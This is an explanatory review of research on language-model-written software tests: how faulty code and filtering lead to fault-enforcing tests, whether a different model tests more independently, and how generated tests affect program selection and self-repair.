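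Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three vaguer versions of each description. Tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description plus the code. This is weak evidence about vague requests in ordinary work, because MBPP problems are simple and well known. A model may infer the intended behaviour from a few words or recognise the problem.

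Even tests written without access to the code missed three in four faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports similarly low detection for AI-written code. Its test suites detected at most about 30 percent of the faults, even with inputs that trigger them and an explicit specification.

### What a passing suite is worth

The miss rates in this experiment are 75 percent for tests written without the code and 86 percent for tests written after it. Take the earlier assumption that 20 percent of programs are wrong before testing and that correct programs always pass. Bayes' rule then gives

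- without the code: (0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 15.8 percent of passing programs are wrong;
- after the code: (0.20 × 0.86) / (0.20 × 0.86 + 0.80) = 17.7 percent are wrong.

Given these numbers, a developer learns little from a pass in either case. But the calculation is only illustrative, because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that are hard to find, and many everyday faults are easy to find.

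An older experiment gives some idea of how much the selection of faulty programs matters. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) picked wrong programs at random instead of choosing the hardest. Averaged over their three collections of tasks, tests written from the description alone detected 69 percent of the faults, and tests written from the description and the faulty code detected 63 percent. At these rates, 7.2 and 8.4 percent of passing programs, respectively, would be wrong. The gap is smaller than in the experiment that chose the hardest programs, and a pass is considerably stronger evidence that a program is correct. The models were also much older, so the selection of faults is not the only difference between the two experiments.

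### Earlier measurements

Huang and colleagues were among the first to measure this effect. They gave eleven models five kinds of prompt, which combined a task description with correct code, incorrect code or no code. With the description alone, about 72 percent of the generated tests had the right expected values, meaning that they passed on a correct program. Adding correct code raised this to 73.9 percent, while adding incorrect code lowered it to 47.1 percent.

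In the same study, replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered accuracy by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model under test had written it. If this counterintuitive result holds up, errors in a model's own code are no more likely to mislead it than errors in other code. However, the differences varied greatly between models, and incorrect code appeared to improve accuracy for some of them.

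Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave models correct expected values and asked whether each was correct. Models accepted fewer of these values when the accompanying Java code contained an injected fault. A later version of the paper added the reasoning model GPT-5-mini, whose accuracy fell from 92 to 65 percent when it had the whole surrounding Java class. Warning a model that the code might be buggy made little difference. Descriptive test names helped, presumably because a name like "shouldThrowForExistingPath" contains part of the specification.

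Huang and colleagues also counted every test that passes on faulty code as a sign that the code had misled the model. Zhao and colleagues object that most such tests are harmless, like the 10 kg test in the parcel example. In their data, 94 percent of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the corrected code. The other 6 percent enforced a fault, because they failed once the code was corrected. Finding such tests requires running each test on both versions.

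### Real faults in Java projects

Zhao and colleagues did this for 233 faults that developers had found and fixed in 17 open-source Java projects. The faults affected 318 methods, and eleven models wrote tests for each method. The information about the method's behaviour varied between prompts.

| What the prompt contained | Tests that enforce the fault | Tests that detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
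| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Faulty code, plus a description the model wrote from it | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Only the description the model wrote from it | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The percentages are small because most tests of a method never trigger its fault. Models wrote about eight times as many fault-enforcing tests, and about a third as many fault-detecting ones, when the prompt contained the faulty code (first row) as when it contained the corrected code (last row). Nobody has the corrected code when they need it, so the last row shows only how much the fault affects the tests.

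The middle rows match what Konstantinou and colleagues found in 2026, that a description helps little when given alongside the faulty code but helps somewhat when it replaces the code. Removing the code without replacing it doesn't solve the problem, because the tests are then based on guesses. Only 57 percent of the tests in the fourth row passed on either version of the code, compared with 81 percent of those written from the description.

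A description that a model writes from faulty code can repeat the fault, as the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) also notes. For the parcel program, it might say that parcels under 20 kg cost $5. Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told the model to look for mistakes in the code before describing what it should do. This lowered fault-enforcing tests to 1.9 percent and raised fault-detecting tests to 5.0 percent. When they read the descriptions from two models, they found the fault in 15 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21 percent of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's. These faulty descriptions accounted for more than half of the methods with fault-enforcing tests. The other descriptions did not contain the fault, and many stated the correct behaviour, which the model must have worked out from names, context and general knowledge.

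Better models alone may not solve the problem. With faulty code in the prompt, reasoning models wrote more fault-enforcing tests than the other models (4.6 versus 2.9 percent) and fewer fault-detecting ones. The models that wrote the most fault-detecting tests from corrected code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code, plausibly because both depend on working out accurately what the code does. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed since.

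### Keeping only the tests that pass

A fault in the code can also enter the tests when a tool checks them against that code, even if the model ignores the code and gets every expected value right. Many test-generation tools run each new test on the current code and keep it only if it passes. TestGen-LLM, a tool at Meta, accepts a test only if it builds, passes reliably and raises coverage, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). *CoverUp* (2024) describes a tool for Python that sends failing tests back to the model and asks it to fix the error.

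Suppose the model has read the parcel specification correctly and writes a test that expects $5 at 20 kg. The test fails on the faulty code. If the tool discards the test, suite A remains. If the tool asks the model to repair the test, the easiest repair is to change $5 to $9, which gives suite B. In both cases the tool has removed the only test that found the fault.

*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that about half of the tests that models generate fail, apparently mostly because their expected values are wrong. The filter saves developers from reviewing all of these failures. But it keeps only the tests that agree with the code, so it improves them only where the code is already correct. Suppose that 60 of 100 generated tests correctly expect $5 at 20 kg and 40 wrongly expect $9. The filter keeps the 60 correct tests if the code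 returns $5, but it keeps the 40 wrong ones if the code returns $9.

Repairing generated tests can make the problem worse. When a test failed to run, Zhao and colleagues returned it to the model with the error message, up to three times. With faulty code in the prompt, this added about 32 fault-enforcing tests per model and only about 18 fault-detecting ones.

This problem predates language models. Older test generators such as EvoSuite also take their expected values from the running program, and they are openly described as regression tools. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) warned that tests built this way hinder repairs.

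### Faults in 145 pull requests

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this process using the history of three large Python projects: SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They injected small faults, such as a reversed comparison, into the functions that 145 accepted pull requests had changed, producing 60,780 faulty versions.

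Charoosaei and colleagues excluded most of these faults from the main experiment. They dropped every fault that the project's own tests caught, reasoning that developers would not have merged such a change. They also dropped faults that a model could not detect within eight attempts, even with the original code for comparison, because some injected changes do not affect a program's behaviour.

For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the difference between them. It then wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass. A real tool would discard a test that still failed, but Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests to find out what such tools throw away.

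| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Enforce the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Detect the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass on both versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail on both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 fault-enforcing tests for every fault-detecting one (Charoosaei and colleagues call the latter "fault-revealing"). The usual tools would do worse than this ratio, because they would discard all of the fault-detecting tests. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas enforced the fault, and the rest did not detect it.

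In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. Even without these cases, fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-detecting tests by at least 2.6 to one.

The results varied across pull requests. At least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test in 92 of the 145, and none did in the other 53. For SciPy, the 95 percent interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4 to 26.2 percent, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

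Charoosaei and colleagues then moved each fault and its test forward through up to 14 months of later pull requests. By the end, between 83 and 91 percent of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. In almost all the other cases, developers had rewritten the faulty code. Seven of the 2,480 tests they followed came to detect the fault.

The persistence figure shows that ordinary changes to the surrounding code rarely expose a wrong expected value. I would be cautious about concluding more from it, because the researchers put the same fault back at every step and left the test unchanged, so the test would normally go on passing. No developer was working with these tests. In a real project, somebody might have received a complaint about the fault, or read the test and questioned it.

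Tests written by the projects' developers provide a better check because they don't depend on the generated tests. Developer-written tests caught the fault at some later pull request in 36.3 percent of cases in SciPy, 6.1 percent in Qiskit and 7.6 percent in pandas. These rates are low partly because the sample included only faults that the existing tests missed when the faults were injected. Before that selection, the existing tests had caught 58.6 percent of the injected faults they could be run against in SciPy, 54.0 percent in Qiskit and 16.0 percent in pandas.

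In their last experiment, Charoosaei and colleagues let up to 24 faults from successive pull requests accumulate in one codebase. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83 to 92 percent of the faults. The developers' tests caught 14 to 30 percent, counting only failures that could be traced to a single fault. Including the other failures raises that to at most 34 to 57 percent.

### Injected faults and real ones

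Injected faults differ from the mistakes that programmers or models make, though they are convenient because the correct version is known. Charoosaei and colleagues found that many of the faults their tests detected were obvious and unrealistic. Such simple changes are easier to spot than a subtle error in an algorithm. The researchers had also removed every fault that a model could not detect. The simple faults and this filtering probably make the detection rates too high.

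The real faults in Zhao and colleagues' experiment are the best available check. There too, more tests enforced a fault than detected one, but the imbalance was much milder, at 3.8 percent of tests against 3.0 percent. Counting by method is closer to what Charoosaei and colleagues did, and by that count an average of 20 percent of the faulty methods got at least one test that enforced a fault, while 14 percent got at least one that detected a fault. Much of the difference is probably because Zhao and colleagues did not make the models revise their tests until the tests passed. So the ratios of 3.5 to 6.5 seem to result from copying and filtering together, and I would not expect copying alone to produce them.

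An injected fault also differs from a model's own mistake because no misunderstanding caused it. A program reversed the check in SciPy, so the model that wrote the test could have got the reversed version only from the code. If a model has misread "20 kg or less", that misreading can still lead it to write a test that expects $9 when it can't see the code.

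## Whether a different model writes more independent tests

The tests in Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis's experiment missed three faults in four even when the test writer could not see the code. People often suggest having a different model write the tests. Whether this helps depends on why the tests miss the faults.

The model may misread the specification the same way in both sessions. It may also write weak tests no matter who wrote the code, either leaving out the 20 kg case or giving the wrong expected price for it. Or the specification may be unclear, so that many readers make the same wrong guess.

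### What each explanation predicts

Suppose models A and B each write code, and each writes tests for its own code and for the other's. The invented figures below are the share of faults the tests would miss if only one explanation were true.

| | A tests A's code | A tests B's code | B tests A's code | B tests B's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misreading | 60% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| B is a weak tester | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
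| Unclear specification | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If a developer who has used B for everything hands the testing to A, a drop in the miss rate from 60 to 30 percent could mean either that B misread the specification twice or that B is just a weak tester. Having B test A's code can distinguish the two explanations. B should find more of A's faults than A does if shared misreading is the problem, and fewer if B is a weak tester. If the specification is unclear, neither swap helps, but adding the missing price should lower all four miss rates.

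When every model tests every model's code, the comparison can be summarised as the average of the same-model cells minus the average of the others. This difference is 30 points in the first row and zero in the other two. Differences in testing ability cancel out because a weak tester raises both averages equally. Real faults will be a mixture, so the useful question is how much each kind contributes.

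### Four models test one another's repairs

*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programs that need repair because the software they run on has changed. For example, a program may print "3" in a newer version of Python where it used to print "Priority.HIGH". The researchers built 73 tasks from the release notes of Python, Node.js and SQLite. Four models chose repairs from a menu of code fragments, and hidden checks determined which repairs were wrong.

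Before repairing anything, each model wrote up to three test inputs per task from the release note, the requirement and a typical example, without seeing the old program or the menu. Chen and colleagues could therefore run any model's inputs on any model's repairs. The table gives the share of each model's wrong first repairs that still passed after adding the test-writing model's inputs to the typical ones, so lower is better. It covers the 21 tasks for which each of the four models wrote at least one usable input.

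| Test writer | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6-35b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.000 | 0.157 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.106 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.200 | 0.257 | 0.268 | 0.021 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 0.400 | 0.157 | 0.214 | 0.234 |

The same-model cells, on the diagonal, average 0.161, and the cross-model cells average 0.187. Models were slightly better at catching their own wrong repairs than each other's, the opposite of what we would expect if a model's tests shared the misreadings behind its repairs. Chen and colleagues say this is consistent with the test writer's capability mattering more than its independence, but they call that a hypothesis because they chose the analysis after seeing their other results.

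GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI, wrote inputs twice with the same prompt. In the run shown in the table, its inputs let through 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs and 12.5% of gpt-oss-20b's. In the other run, they let through 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's and none of gpt-oss-20b's. Two runs of one model can therefore differ by 13 points, which is much larger than the difference of less than three points between the two averages.

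The result also depends heavily on GPT-5.6-luna, which caught all of its own wrong repairs while the other writers missed many of them. Excluding that model reverses the comparison, with same-model cells averaging 0.215 and cross-model cells 0.156. Over all 52 affected tasks in the main test set, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.260 and 0.246.

The effect of the writer's capability is clearer over those 52 tasks. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs let through between 4 and 18 percent of each model's wrong repairs, and Qwen3-8B's let through between 33 and 39 percent. Much of this gap arises because Qwen3-8B wrote usable tests for only 23 of the tasks. On the 21 shared tasks, the four writers' inputs differed much less when run against every wrong repair on the menu, letting through between 7.5 and 10.9 percent.

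Chen and colleagues also tested three models' repairs with the models' own inputs and with inputs from GPT-5.6-luna. The models' own inputs let through far more of their wrong repairs (for gpt-oss-20b, 34 percent against 8 percent). This looks like shared misreading, and the researchers say that a model which misreads a release note tends to write tests that agree with the misreading. But GPT-5.6-luna was also the strongest test writer, and the swap went only one way, so the comparison cannot show whether its inputs caught more wrong repairs because they came from a different model or from a stronger one.

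A more basic limitation is that the models wrote only the test inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software. A model that had misread the release note could miss a revealing input, but it could not write a wrong expected value, so Suite B in the parcel example could not arise.

The models did have to make one judgement about expected results, which was to mark each input on which they thought the old output was no longer required. A stricter version of the check dropped those inputs, and this raised the share of all wrong repairs that got through by 9 to 12 percentage points for all four models. The models tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change. Since all four made this error in the same way, a different test writer will probably not correct it.

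### When the model also writes the expected values

*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared tests with and without model-written expected outputs. It ran models' solutions to 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, on tests from the same models. When a model wrote random inputs and an official solution supplied the expected outputs, the model's code passed up to 5 percentage points more often than on the official tests. When the model also wrote the expected outputs, its code passed up to 40 points more often than on the official tests.

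This suggests shared misreading, since unrelated errors in the expected values would have lowered the pass rate. However, a model that must work out the outputs itself may choose easier inputs, which would raise the pass rate without any shared error. Zhang and colleagues used models that are now old, and in this part of the work each model tested only its own code.

They also pooled test inputs from different models, again with official outputs, and the pooled sets were better at rejecting wrong solutions written by people. The models' own wrong solutions tended to fail the same tests, but the test inputs they wrote were less alike. A second model may therefore be more useful for thinking of inputs than for working out the expected outputs, although some of the improvement may come from the pooled sets having more tests.

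Expected values written by models also cause false alarms. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had three of their models write whole programs along with tests that included expected outputs. These tests rejected 65 percent of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49 percent of qwen3.6-35b's and 13 percent of GPT-5.6-luna's, because the expected outputs were wrong.

GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger writer, did much better on this measure but was poor at catching its own rare faults. It wrote 23 wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, and 15 of them passed both the check on that input and the model's own tests. The model wrote each program and its tests in the same response, so the code may have influenced the tests. The faults were also hard to find by other means, as an input that the researchers wrote from the release note caught only 4 of the 15.

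*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found even more false alarms on requests taken from the histories of real Python projects. Four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. The researchers ran these suites on the developers' correct code and, when available, on wrong code for the same request.

| Test writer | Suites that pass the correct code | Suites that fail wrong code | Projects with wrong code to test |
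|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

A suite that fails nearly everything will also fail most wrong code, so the second column means little without the first. GLM-5.2 has the best figure for wrong code. If 200 programs in 1,000 are wrong, as assumed before, its suites would fail 167 of the wrong programs and 462 of the correct ones, so nearly three in four failures would be false alarms. A second test writer with the same habits would produce more false alarms.

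Some of the suites did not run, which may explain part of the problem. The specifications probably explain more of it. Models wrote them from the developers' hidden tests, with instructions to describe only the behaviour those tests check. A test writer that goes further has to guess what the program should do, and may guess differently from the developers. The figures for wrong code are also very uncertain; for example, Fable 5's 13 percent has a 95 percent interval from 1 to 29. And since the wrong code came from projects where the test writer had itself failed, the experiment has no results from one model testing another's code to compare.

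### What the request leaves out

The best evidence for the unclear-specification explanation comes from Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. They wrote short requests that sound complete but leave out some cases. One request is for a function that limits a number to a range, without specifying what should happen if the lower bound is above the upper bound. The full specification requires an error, but the models' code typically returned a number.

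In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 programs for eight such requests, and 30 of the programs were faulty. Sonnet then wrote the tests without seeing the code. The number of tests stayed the same while the information changed:

- With the request, and an instruction to include invalid inputs and edge cases, the tests detected 18 of the 30 faults.
- With the request, and an instruction to list the behaviours to test before writing anything, they detected 2.
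- With the full specification as a paragraph of prose, they detected 27.
- With the full specification as a list of rules and one test per rule, they detected all 30.

The content of the specification accounted for most of the difference, and the list format added a little. Haeri and Ghelichi then kept the programs fixed and changed which model wrote the tests. They ran six models, with and without the rules, on the 30 faulty and 18 correct programs.

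| Test writer | Faults detected, request only | Faults detected, with rules | False alarms, request only | False alarms, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73% | 93% | 89% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 100% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 77% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

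Without the rules, the choice of model matters a lot, and the strongest model is not the best at finding faults. Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms but found only half the faults, presumably because it mostly avoided cases that the request did not settle. With the rules, every model found at least 93 percent of the faults. GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.5 also stopped raising false alarms, which had come from the unclear specification. The two weakest models still raised many because they got expected values wrong even after reading the right answer.

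These numbers show little sign of shared misreading. Sonnet found every fault in this comparison, even though it wrote half of the faulty programs. In the main study, when Sonnet wrote tests without the rules, it detected 11 of 15 faults in Haiku's code, 7 of 15 in its own and 2 of 11 in Opus's. Its detection rate for its own code falls between the other two, as expected if stronger models simply make subtler mistakes.

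However, these comparisons are rough, because changing the set-up can apparently affect the results as much as changing the model. Without the rules, Sonnet found 60 percent of the faults in the main experiment and 100 percent in the later one, which used the same programs but a different software interface.

Asking the same model for more tests did not make up for the missing information. In six further tasks, published standards or common library conventions determined the right answers. One set of tests written without these rules found 9 of 29 faults and two sets together found 15, but eight sets still found only 15. The tests missed cases such as internet addresses with leading zeros, which the request never mentioned. Haeri and Ghelichi appear to have used one model for all eight sets, so a mixture of models might have done better.

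A model also could not reliably fill the gaps by writing the rules itself. When Sonnet derived rules from the request, tests based on them found 47 percent of the faults. A prompt that emphasised error conditions raised this to 100 percent, but a third of the checks on correct code then gave false alarms. One invented rule required a Roman-numeral reader to be case-sensitive, so a test rejected a program for accepting "iv".

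Haeri and Ghelichi chose requests with something missing, so their results do not show how common such requests are. The rules also contain much of what the final check examines, so a tester who has them would be expected to find more faults. On 24 problems from HumanEval, whose descriptions are much more complete, the rules made little difference. Five models wrote 360 programs, of which 22 were faulty. Tests written by the same model as the code found 14 of the 22 faults without the rules and 13 with them.

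Gemini 3.5 Flash, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 produced seven of those 22 faults and detected none of them, with or without the rules. A misreading shared by the code and its tests could explain this, even with a clear specification, but the seven faults could also just be hard to detect. Nobody gave these programs to another model to test, so the cause is unclear.

### Errors that different models share

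A different model can help only if it makes different errors, and models' errors overlap considerably. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer, and more often if they are from the same family. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), found that similarity between two models makes one less useful for supervising the other. Both Kim's and Goel's studies found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable.

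Gorbett and colleagues separate two reasons why a pair of models might both be wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' error rates and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, written in terms of error rates and correlation. If both models are wrong 20 percent of the time and ρ is 0.36, they are both wrong 9.8 percent of the time. If the second model is replaced by an equally accurate one whose errors are less correlated with the first's, with ρ at 0.26, this falls to 8.2 percent. A more accurate second model helps more in this example. If it is wrong only 10 percent of the time, the figure falls to 6.3 percent, even with ρ still at 0.36.

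Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 open models that judged whether claims were true or false. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The judgements came from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations, so they are indirect evidence about written answers and even less direct evidence about code.

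Coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 chains of twenty programming requests each. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16 percent of the chains, and all ten succeeded on another 16 percent. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain of either kind would be expected. The stronger models completed the same requests as the weaker ones, plus some more.

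Multiple-choice questions are nevertheless weak evidence about tests. With four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time, and question writers often include a tempting wrong option that makes agreement more likely. In a test, the expected value can be almost anything, and a fault stays hidden only if a wrong expected value matches the code's wrong output. If the code returns $9 at 20 kg and the test expects $7, both are wrong, but the test fails and somebody looks at the code.

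A multiple-choice question also supplies the input, whereas a tester has to think of trying 20 kg. The two models in these studies do the same task, but writing a condition in code and working out one price are different tasks. A model can get the condition wrong and the price right. Wrong answer keys also partly explain the finding that agreement rises with accuracy. Accurate models have few errors left, and some of those will be on questions with a wrong answer key, where two models that are both right count as making the same mistake.

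### Which explanation fits, and how to find out

When the request leaves a case open, the unclear specification is the best-supported explanation for what the tests miss. Supplying the missing rules brought six quite different test writers to nearly the same detection rate, and no change of model had done that. When the specification is clear, the tester's ability seems to matter more than whether it also wrote the code. Weak models write fewer usable tests and more wrong expected values, regardless of whose code they test.

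Shared misreading remains plausible, although it has the least direct support and the least direct testing. When Nogueira and colleagues had programs vote, voting helped more when the programs came from different models than when they came from the same one, so some mistakes are specific to a model. The matrix in *Accepted but Wrong* is the right kind of experiment, but it leaves out expected values, where a misreading would do the most damage.

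A better experiment would use several models of similar ability from different families. Each model would write code for the same tasks and would write tests for them in separate sessions, without seeing the code. Every task would have an ordinary specification and a second version in which someone who knows the intended behaviour has settled the cases the first leaves open. Half of the test-writing sessions would use a fixed list of inputs, so that only the expected values could differ. In the other half, the models would choose their own inputs. Each model would also write its tests more than once, to show how much its results vary by chance.

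A correct reference program would then show which expected values are wrong, and these could be divided into those that match the faulty code's output and those that do not. If each model misreads specifications in its own way, matching errors should be more common when the same model wrote both the code and the tests, even with the settled specification. If weak testing is the cause, some models should test poorly no matter which model wrote the code. If the specification is the cause, matching errors should be common across all pairs of models with the ordinary version and rare with the settled one.

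Such an experiment would need about 260 independent faults per group to distinguish a miss rate of 16 percent from one of 26 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Distinguishing 16.1 percent from 18.7 percent would take more than 3,000 per group.

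## What happens when generated tests choose or repair the code

In the experiments described so far, a wrong test let faulty code through or raised a false alarm, but the code stayed the same. Many tools, however, act on test results. Some generate many programs and use generated tests to choose one, while others send a failing test back to the model, which rewrites the code. Either way, a wrong expected value in a test can leave the user with a worse program than the model would have produced without tests.

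### Choosing a program by agreement

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, proposed a selection rule that later methods still build on. A model writes many programs for one request and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. The score of a group S is

f(S) = (number of programs in S) × (number of tests they pass),

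and CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. Unlike the majority votes at run time described earlier, this choice happens once, before anyone uses the program.

With code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, the rule raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. It assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. The second assumption fails when many of the programs misread the problem in the same way, because they can then pass the same tests.

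Suppose a model writes ten programs that price parcels. Four are right, and six wrongly charge $9 for a 20 kg parcel. The model also writes ten tests. Six of the tests don't include a 20 kg parcel, and every program passes those. Of the four that do, three expect $9 and one expects $5.

| Price the programs charge at 20 kg | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 (right) | 4 | 7 | 28 |
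| $9 (wrong) | 6 | 9 | 54 |

Picking a program at random would give the right one four times in ten, but CodeT always picks a wrong one here. As with majority votes, larger samples don't help when a mistake is this common. If the six wrong programs had each contained a different mistake, each would have scored at most 9, and the group of right programs would have scored much higher.

The group of correct programs can also win when it is the smaller group, if the tests are right more often than the programs. For example, 45 correct programs that pass 90 tests (45 × 90 = 4,050) beat 55 wrong ones that pass 70 (55 × 70 = 3,850). But this requires the model to interpret the request more accurately when it writes tests than when it writes code.

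One HumanEval problem asks for a list sorted in ascending or descending order, depending on "sum(first index value, last index value)". Four programs added up the whole list and passed 138 generated tests. Three added only the first and last values, as intended, and passed 158. CodeT multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, so it chose the misreading, by 552 to 474. A later variant, in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), uses the square root of the number of programs, which gives group size less weight. It would still choose the misreading here, by 276 to 274.

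With a weaker model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program among the samples but not in the top group. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute a fifth of these cases to issues such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description.

In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to identify bad tests without knowing which programs are right. They leave out one test, rank the programs by the remaining tests, and check whether the programs that pass the omitted test rank higher. Tests that disagree with the rest get little or no weight. They prove that, in expectation, this separates tests that favour correct programs from tests that favour wrong ones, provided the tests on average favour correct programs by a large enough margin. The parcel example doesn't meet this condition because three of the four tests at 20 kg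 favour the wrong programs, so the method would discard the only test that expects $5.

### Agreement among newer models

Agreement between programs is still a useful sign of correctness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) ran programs from four models on shared inputs for the 164 problems of HumanEval+. All four programs behaved identically on 147 problems, and the agreed program passed the hidden tests 95.2 percent of the time. On the 17 problems where the programs differed, the most common behaviour was correct 52.9 percent of the time.

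These percentages correspond to 7 wrong answers with full agreement and 8 without it, so nearly half of the errors showed no disagreement, though some of the 7 unanimous groups might have split on other inputs. The best single model solved 93.3 percent of the problems, compared with 90.9 percent for the consensus. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen call this kind of failure the "popularity trap" because choosing by consensus discards correct minority solutions.

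Choosing by agreement also helps much less now that a model's first program is usually right. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, had three Gemini models write 50 programs per problem at three levels of reasoning effort. They ran the programs on inputs written by the model and chose a program from the largest group with identical results. On the 378 problems of MBPP+, this scored between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than taking the first program with valid syntax.

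The inputs mattered more than the voting rule. For one Gemini model on HumanEval+, selection reached 97.2 percent with varied inputs that the model generated, but 86.6 percent with the examples in the problem description. None of these inputs came with an expected output, so a model could not skew the vote by writing a wrong one.

### Repairing a program until its tests pass

If a program correctly charges $5 for a 20 kg parcel and a generated test expects $9, the test fails, and the model has to determine whether the code or the test is wrong. If it changes the code to match the test, it will break a correct program, and the tests will then pass.

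In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how often repair helps and how often it hurts. Each of four models wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description. When a test failed, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, and revised the program, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved and includes a comparison using tests known to be correct.

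| Model | First attempt | After repair with its own tests | After repair with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.4 | 92.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 79.3 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 73.8 | 67.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 81.7 | 75.6 | 84.1 |

All four models did worse after repairing their programs with their own tests, though on MBPP+ GPT-4o's score didn't change, while the other three lost between 1.6 and 7.4 points. The models can evidently repair code when the tests are right, although the last column may overstate their ability if the feedback came from the same tests used for scoring.

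Most of the generated tests were right. Between 10 and 15 percent of the expected outputs were wrong on HumanEval, and between 13 and 23 percent on MBPP. But a single wrong output can start a bad repair, and between 41 and 56 percent of the suites contained at least one. The errors tended to fall on the same problems. 59 percent of GPT-4o's HumanEval suites were entirely right, compared with the roughly 34 percent expected if its errors had been spread at random over suites of ten tests.

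Even so, a failing test was more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of a real fault. GPT-4o's first program was correct on about 88 of every 100 HumanEval+ problems, and its test suite contained a wrong test on about 41. So on at least 29 problems, a correct program was paired with a suite that contained a wrong test, while at most 12 programs had a fault to find. Better models will write fewer wrong tests but also fewer wrong programs, so the share of false alarms won't necessarily fall.

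The balance is better on harder problems, where more of the programs need repair. On 450 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved from 46.0 to 48.0 percent. The other three models still got worse, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 55.8 to 49.3 percent.

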